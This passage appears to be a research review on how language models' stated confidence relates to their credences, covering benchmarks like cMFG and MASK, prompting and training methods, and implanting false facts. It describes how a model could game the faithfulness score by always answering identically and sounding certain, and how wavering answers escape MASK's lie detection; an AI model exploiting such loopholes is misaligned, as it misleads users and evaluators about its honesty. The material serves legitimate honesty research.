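Eight heads in ten tosses give 0.75. If the model adopts that credence and states 0.95, its reporting error is 0.20.

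In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models arrive at such values. They showed seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 tosses of coins that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. After each toss, they asked the model to predict the next one. They took its estimate from the token probabilities of the two options, averaged over both orders. The estimates usually moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models stayed too close to 50%, while those of larger models often went too far towards 0% or 100%. The smaller models also gave visibly different estimates when they saw all the tosses in a single prompt.

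The overshoot could be a credence error, but the question asked for a prediction, so the larger models may instead have been more inclined to give their best guess. Asking for a probability and offering bets on the same coin would help separate the two explanations.

The planted value also depends on what a model expects before it sees any tosses. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) attributes poor estimates mainly to bad starting assumptions rather than to faulty updating. If a model begins as if it had already seen ten heads and ten tails, its credence after eight heads in ten tosses should be 0.60, compared with 0.75 from a uniform prior. After 80 heads in 100 tosses, the gap shrinks to 0.75 versus 0.79. Researchers can therefore be surer of the value they have planted if they use long sequences.

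Experimenters have less control over a model's credence when they give it richer evidence. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), models handled supporting evidence well. Conflicting evidence tended to lower their confidence, but the effect was not statistically significant. Only GPT-4o, when it stated its confidence in words, showed the expected drop in both confidence and accuracy. This is a problem for planting credences in the middle of the scale, where the evidence usually points both ways.

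### Credences planted by training

A model can still read the evidence in a prompt when it answers, so it can calculate a probability from that evidence on request. Learning from evidence spread over many training examples is closer to how a model acquires most of its knowledge. But researchers rarely know how often a real fact occurs in the training data. *The Future of Facts* (2026) therefore uses invented facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The researchers trained models on paraphrases of each fact, then tested whether the models could produce it, recognise it and reject a false alternative. The training included none of these three kinds of question.

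In the most relevant experiment, *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on individual tosses of named coins whose chances of landing heads the researchers had set. Each toss was written as a short computer program. A coin might land heads in 70% of the examples, but no example mentioned a probability. The fine-tuned models could still state whether a coin was biased, whereas GPT-3.5 essentially failed when given up to 200 such examples in a prompt instead.

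These coins are useful because the model can learn their bias only from the training examples, not from their names. But fine-tuning on tosses that land heads 70% of the time pushes the token probability of heads towards 0.7 in the training format, even if the model represents nothing about the coin's bias. Only questions in other formats, such as a request for the probability or an offer to bet, can test whether the model has learned something more general.

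Planted facts are harder to interpret than planted chances. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) fine-tuned models on invented biographies, controlled how often each fact appeared and measured miscalibration. Such experiments can relate a model's probabilities to how often it saw a fact, but that frequency doesn't determine a correct credence. If nothing contradicts a birthday, a person may be as sure of it after reading it once as after reading it ten times. If seven documents gave one birthday and three another, a reader who trusted most documents could be nearly certain of the first rather than 70% sure.

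The method of planting a fact also matters. According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), training on both sides of invented conversations implanted false facts as effectively as training on invented documents, but training on the assistant's replies alone worked less well. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a method that trains a model once to accept whatever facts a special section of its prompt contains. In some tests this worked almost as well as training the model separately on each fact, but in others it fell short. Both methods aim at full acceptance, so they offer little help in planting a credence of 0.7.

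Researchers could use coins like these to split the error in a stated confidence. They would train a model on a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, ask for the probability of heads in one conversation, and offer bets on heads at various odds in others. If the model stated 0.90 but accepted only bets that break even at a probability of 0.70 or below, it would probably have a reporting error of 0.20. If it also accepted bets that break even at 0.85 or above, it would more likely have learned the wrong bias, which is a credence error. Caution about betting could also produce the first result, so the researchers would need to include coins whose chances the prompt states, to see at what odds the model bets when there is nothing to learn. The answer would apply only to coins, since a model might report learned chances accurately but exaggerate its confidence in a half-remembered date.

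## What happens when a readout becomes the benchmark or training target for honesty?

Researchers have to choose a readout to score or train models for honesty, although no one has yet settled which readout measures credence. Most choose answer frequency and call it "intrinsic confidence". Any fault in that readout becomes part of the benchmark's definition of honesty, and training can pass the fault on to the model.

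### The faithfulness score

The score that Yona and colleagues introduced in 2024 handles a response with n claims by averaging the gap between decisiveness and confidence:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|.

Suppose a model writes, "David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. I think it came out in 1998." Going by the wording alone, a reader might give the first claim a probability of 1 and the second 0.7. If 19 of 20 further samples are compatible with Fincher and 8 of 20 with 1998, the confidences are 0.95 and 0.40. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.30, so the response scores 0.825, which is one minus the average gap.

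A plain average of such scores would be misleading. A model that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1, so its average faithfulness equals its average answer frequency. It might score 0.95 on easy questions and 0.60 on hard ones without changing how it words its answers. Conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG) corrects for this by sorting the answers into ten bins by confidence, averaging faithfulness within each bin and giving the bins equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5 overall, with bin averages ranging from about 0.05 in the lowest bin to 0.95 in the highest.

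Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording that ignores the model's confidence. This is correct for a model that never hedges, but other uninformative strategies do better. If a model words every claim with the same decisiveness d, its average gap over evenly spread confidence levels is

(d² + (1 − d)²) / 2,

which is 0.5 for d = 1 but only 0.25 for d = 0.5. A model that called every answer an even chance would therefore have a cMFG of about 0.75, although its wording would tell users nothing about which answers it was surer of. Picking d at random from the whole range would give about 0.67. Only a score above 0.75 shows, without further evidence, that the wording follows the readout.

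Most published scores are lower than that. In the 2024 tests, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models scored 0.52 to 0.57 with a plain prompt, because they never hedged. Instructions to hedge raised Gemini Ultra to 0.70 and GPT-4 to 0.63 at best, but the correlation between decisiveness and answer frequency stayed weak. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives a typical range of 0.5 to 0.7 for current models, but doesn't name the models it covers.

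### Three readouts of the same reasoning

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* tests how much the score depends on the readout. The researchers compared the wording of each step in a model's reasoning with three estimates of its confidence in that step:

- DeepConf uses token probabilities. It averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the top few candidates for each token, which gives a high value when one candidate has nearly all the probability.
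- RCC also starts from token probabilities, but weights them using the model's activations and carries some confidence over from earlier steps.
- The sampling estimate keeps the prompt and the earlier steps, draws ten new continuations, and takes the share that another model judges consistent with the original step.

The seven models included an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its reasoning), the full DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The other four were a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with and without training on reasoning. The questions covered mathematics, science, law and other reasoning tasks. Averaged over five sets of questions, decisiveness was 0.717 for the distilled model and 0.628 for QwQ-32B. The three readouts gave these results:

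| Readout | Distilled 8B: confidence | Distilled 8B: faithfulness | QwQ-32B: confidence | QwQ-32B: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConf | 0.766 | 0.784 | 0.694 | 0.759 |
| RCC | 0.730 | 0.771 | 0.813 | 0.734 |
| Sampling | 0.682 | 0.660 | 0.760 | 0.674 |

The distilled model is more faithful than QwQ-32B by the first two readouts but less faithful by the third. On competition mathematics, the readout also determines whether the distilled model looks too cautious or too confident. Its decisiveness averaged 0.834, below DeepConf's 0.909 but above the sampling estimate of 0.734. Across whole reasoning traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.631 with DeepConf but only 0.104 with the sampling estimate.

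Most scores for these two models fell between 0.64 and 0.78, but they are not on the same scale as the 0.5 to 0.7 for ordinary cMFG because they come from a variant that averages only over the range of confidence a model actually shows. If that range is 0.7 to 0.9, a model that always sounds 80% sure scores about 0.95, and one that never hedges scores 0.80.

DeepConf's level is also partly set by convention. Its raw values have no upper limit, so the researchers divide them by 8 and cap the result at 1. A raw value of 6 becomes 0.75, so a step with a decisiveness of 0.70 looks slightly too cautious. If they divided by 10 instead, the value would be 0.60 and the same step would look overconfident.

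The researchers suggest that models may have no single signal of uncertainty that is consistent across estimators. They may be right, but many reasoning steps are also hard to assign a credence to. "Let me try another approach" is neither true nor false, and a high token probability for "Wait, maybe" means only that the model was likely to write those words. This complicates their finding that training on reasoning made models less faithful. On graduate-level science questions, the training lowered Llama's decisiveness from 0.80 to 0.46, while both token-based readouts rose slightly. The trained model may have sounded more doubtful than it was, or it may have been in real doubt and given high probability to the phrases that expressed it.

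### Letting each model define its own hedges

Faithfulness scores give a model's "perhaps" the meaning that human readers give it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* instead derives the meaning of each phrase from how the model uses it. For each of 13 models and 11 sets of questions, the paper averages the answer frequency of all the sentences in which the model used a given phrase. If a model wrote "perhaps" only where its samples agreed 90% of the time, "perhaps" would mean 0.9 for that model, and anyone who knew this could interpret the word correctly.

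The meanings held up fairly well within a set of questions, where the average error in predicting a sentence's answer frequency from its phrase was 0.08 to 0.16. Applying the meanings from one set to another raised the error to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so someone who learned the model's vocabulary on one subject could badly misread it on another.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its answer frequency varied very little from phrase to phrase, so predicting the same number for every phrase would have worked almost as well. Most models seemed to rank their phrases in a consistent order across subjects, but much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the average rank correlation between sets of questions fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

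These results are bad news for users who want to know whether a model would repeat its answer. They are weaker evidence about honesty, because the study's only readout was answer frequency. If a model tends to give its best guess, its answer frequencies will be close to 1 even where its credences differ, so different hedges would accompany nearly the same frequencies even if they reflected those credences.

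### A benchmark for outright lies

MASK, Ren and colleagues' test for lies told under pressure, counts a statement as a lie only if it contradicts the belief MASK has assigned to the model. To assign one, MASK prompts the model about the same fact more than once in neutral settings and treats the answer as the model's belief if the responses agree. If they conflict, MASK assigns the model no belief on that question, and no answer it gives under pressure counts as a lie.

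MASK doesn't record a lie on questions where the model's answers waver. This is a sensible precaution against mistaking random variation for deceit, but it means a model that wavered on every question could say anything under pressure without MASK recording a lie. MASK also assigns the same belief to a model that always answers "yes" whether its credence is 0.6 or 0.99, so it can detect a switch from "yes" to "no" but not an exaggeration from 60% to 99%.

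### Prompting models to hedge

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tried to raise faithfulness through prompts alone. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. The most effective prompts described the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging language. Compared with a simple request to express uncertainty, these prompts raised average cMFG by up to 0.24 and left accuracy largely unchanged. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works, GPT-4o mini's cMFG rose from 0.57 to 0.75.

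Nearly two thirds of GPT-4o mini's gain came from the hedging advice. When Liu and colleagues removed the passages about self-awareness and kept the rest, the model still scored 0.68 to 0.69. Since a model that gives every answer an even chance of being correct would score about 0.75, the average doesn't show how much of the improvement came from hedging the answers that warranted it rather than from hedging more. In a separate comparison, human raters preferred the MetaFaith responses 83% of the time. This suggests people found the hedging useful, but it could still be a poor match for any credence.

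The main results use one readout, agreement among 20 further responses. Liu and colleagues generated these by beam search, which looks for the most probable responses instead of drawing them at random, so the share that agree isn't quite an answer frequency. They tried other readouts in early experiments but left them out of the main ones because those readouts aligned poorly with the models' wording. This choice favours the conclusion that a prompt worked, because a readout that doesn't match the wording may be the one that reveals a misreport.

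*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* later tested the most effective type of MetaFaith prompt on reasoning models. Average faithfulness barely changed on any of the paper's three estimates, including the one from sampling. This doesn't overturn the original result, because reasoning models may respond less to such prompts, but no second readout has confirmed that result either.

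### Training models on hedged answers

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained the model itself to hedge instead. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and, for each answer, calculated the share of the others that did not contradict it. They used a table to convert that share into a phrase, such as "possible" for 0.40 to 0.55, "very likely" for 0.80 to 0.90 and "certain" above 0.90. They then added these phrases to the model's own answers and trained it on them, without marking which answers were correct.

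cMFG rose from 0.52 to 0.78 for OLMo2 13B and from 0.53 to 0.79 for OLMo2 7B with the phrases woven into the sentences. Tülu3 8B reached 0.71 in the same setting. The two OLMo2 scores are higher than any fixed hedge could achieve. The 13B model kept most of its gain on two other question sets, scoring 0.76 and 0.77, and lost between 0.4 and 3.3 percentage points of accuracy.

Eikema and colleagues also checked whether training had changed the answers themselves. They grouped the responses by meaning and found that the distribution differed only slightly more between the trained and untrained models than between two batches from the untrained model. This strengthens the experiment because, if answer frequency is the credence, training changed the model's stated confidence and left its credence almost unchanged.

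Some of the resulting sentences show the problem with that assumption. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained 13B model replied that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to be the director. It worded about a third of its PopQA answers as "impossible", the phrase for a share of 0.1 or less. A model whose samples scatter over 20 names may have little confidence in any of them, but it hasn't ruled them all out, and a person in that position would say she didn't know.

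Training and evaluation used different judges of contradiction, but both measured confidence by agreement among samples. Eikema and colleagues also trained a version that predicts a number from the model's activations, and it scored 0.81. It was also trained to match agreement among samples, so it isn't an independent check. Without another measure, such as bets or abstentions, the experiment can't show whether the new hedges match anything except that agreement.

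### A failed experiment and its rescue

Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence on almost every trivia question, to state confidence that matched its repeated-sampling results. He fixed the method and the criteria for success in advance. For each of 2,000 questions, he drew ten answers, counted how many were right, and set a target confidence ranging from 5% if none were right to 95% if all ten were. He then kept only the 1,107 questions on which the most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn false answers.

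The experiment failed. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. The filter had removed nearly all the questions with low targets, so the model could do well in training by stating 95% confidence every time.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, an unplanned change he labels exploratory. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at chance. But the trained model almost always gave one of two confidence levels. Its stated confidence was 5% on 494 of the 1,000 test questions, where it was right 22.3% of the time, and 95% on 498, where it was right 77.1% of the time. Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points, so training had changed the answers as well as the confidence.

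The targets reflected how often the model's sampled answers were right more than how often they agreed with each other. Cacioli describes the targets as derived from the model's own samples, not an external source of truth, but counting right answers requires an answer key. If Gemma said "Sydney" ten times when asked for the capital of Australia, a target based on agreement would be 95%, while his method gives 5%. The rescued model therefore learned something about which questions it tends to get wrong. That is useful to users, but the model may misstate its credence when it is confident in a wrong answer. Cacioli also measured token probabilities and trained probes on the original model, but he used them to predict right answers, not to check whether the new statements were faithful.

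### Learning to predict one's own samples

In their 2026 overview, Yona and colleagues accept that a faithful hedge is a forecast of whether the model would repeat its answer, so "I am confident" means that it would probably give the same answer if asked again. They consider this achievable because the model contains all the information it needs to make that forecast, whereas knowing whether an answer is true also depends on the world. Under their definition, it is not a problem if a model learns to predict its own sampling variation, because that is the goal.

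Using answer frequency as a training target is a problem if honesty concerns belief. Suppose a model always gives its best guess and honestly says it is 70% sure. Because it gives the same answer every time, training would teach it to say "certain" instead. Its faithfulness score would rise from 0.7 to 1 even though its statement had become less honest.

What the model learns also depends on the sampling settings. If a model chooses between two answers and gives one of them in 88% of samples at a temperature of 1, it gives that answer in about 95% at 0.7, the temperature Cacioli used. With the table Eikema and colleagues used, the model would learn to say "very likely" from the first set of samples and "certain" from the second.

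Rewarding the faithfulness score directly could have a worse effect, because a model can close the gap between decisiveness and answer frequency by changing either one. If it gives the same answer every time and always sounds certain, both are 1 and every response gets a perfect score. Eikema and colleagues avoided this by fixing their targets before training and checking the answers afterwards.

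A model may also learn to hedge without using any information about its own state. Yona and colleagues warn of rules such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure. Such a rule could work well on new questions, since Ghosh and colleagues found that the words of a question alone often predict how much a model's answers will vary. One check is whether a different model, trained on the same hedges, can predict them equally well. If it can, the hedges probably reflect the question more than anything specific to the first model. Fixed training examples also become obsolete, so a model that learned to hedge about a date may keep hedging after further training has taught it the date.

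Researchers could test what a model has learned from training on answer frequency by asking it about a draw from an urn in which 70% of the balls are yellow. If the model said it was 70% sure of yellow before the training and says it is certain afterwards, it has learned to report how consistently it answers instead of how likely the answer is.
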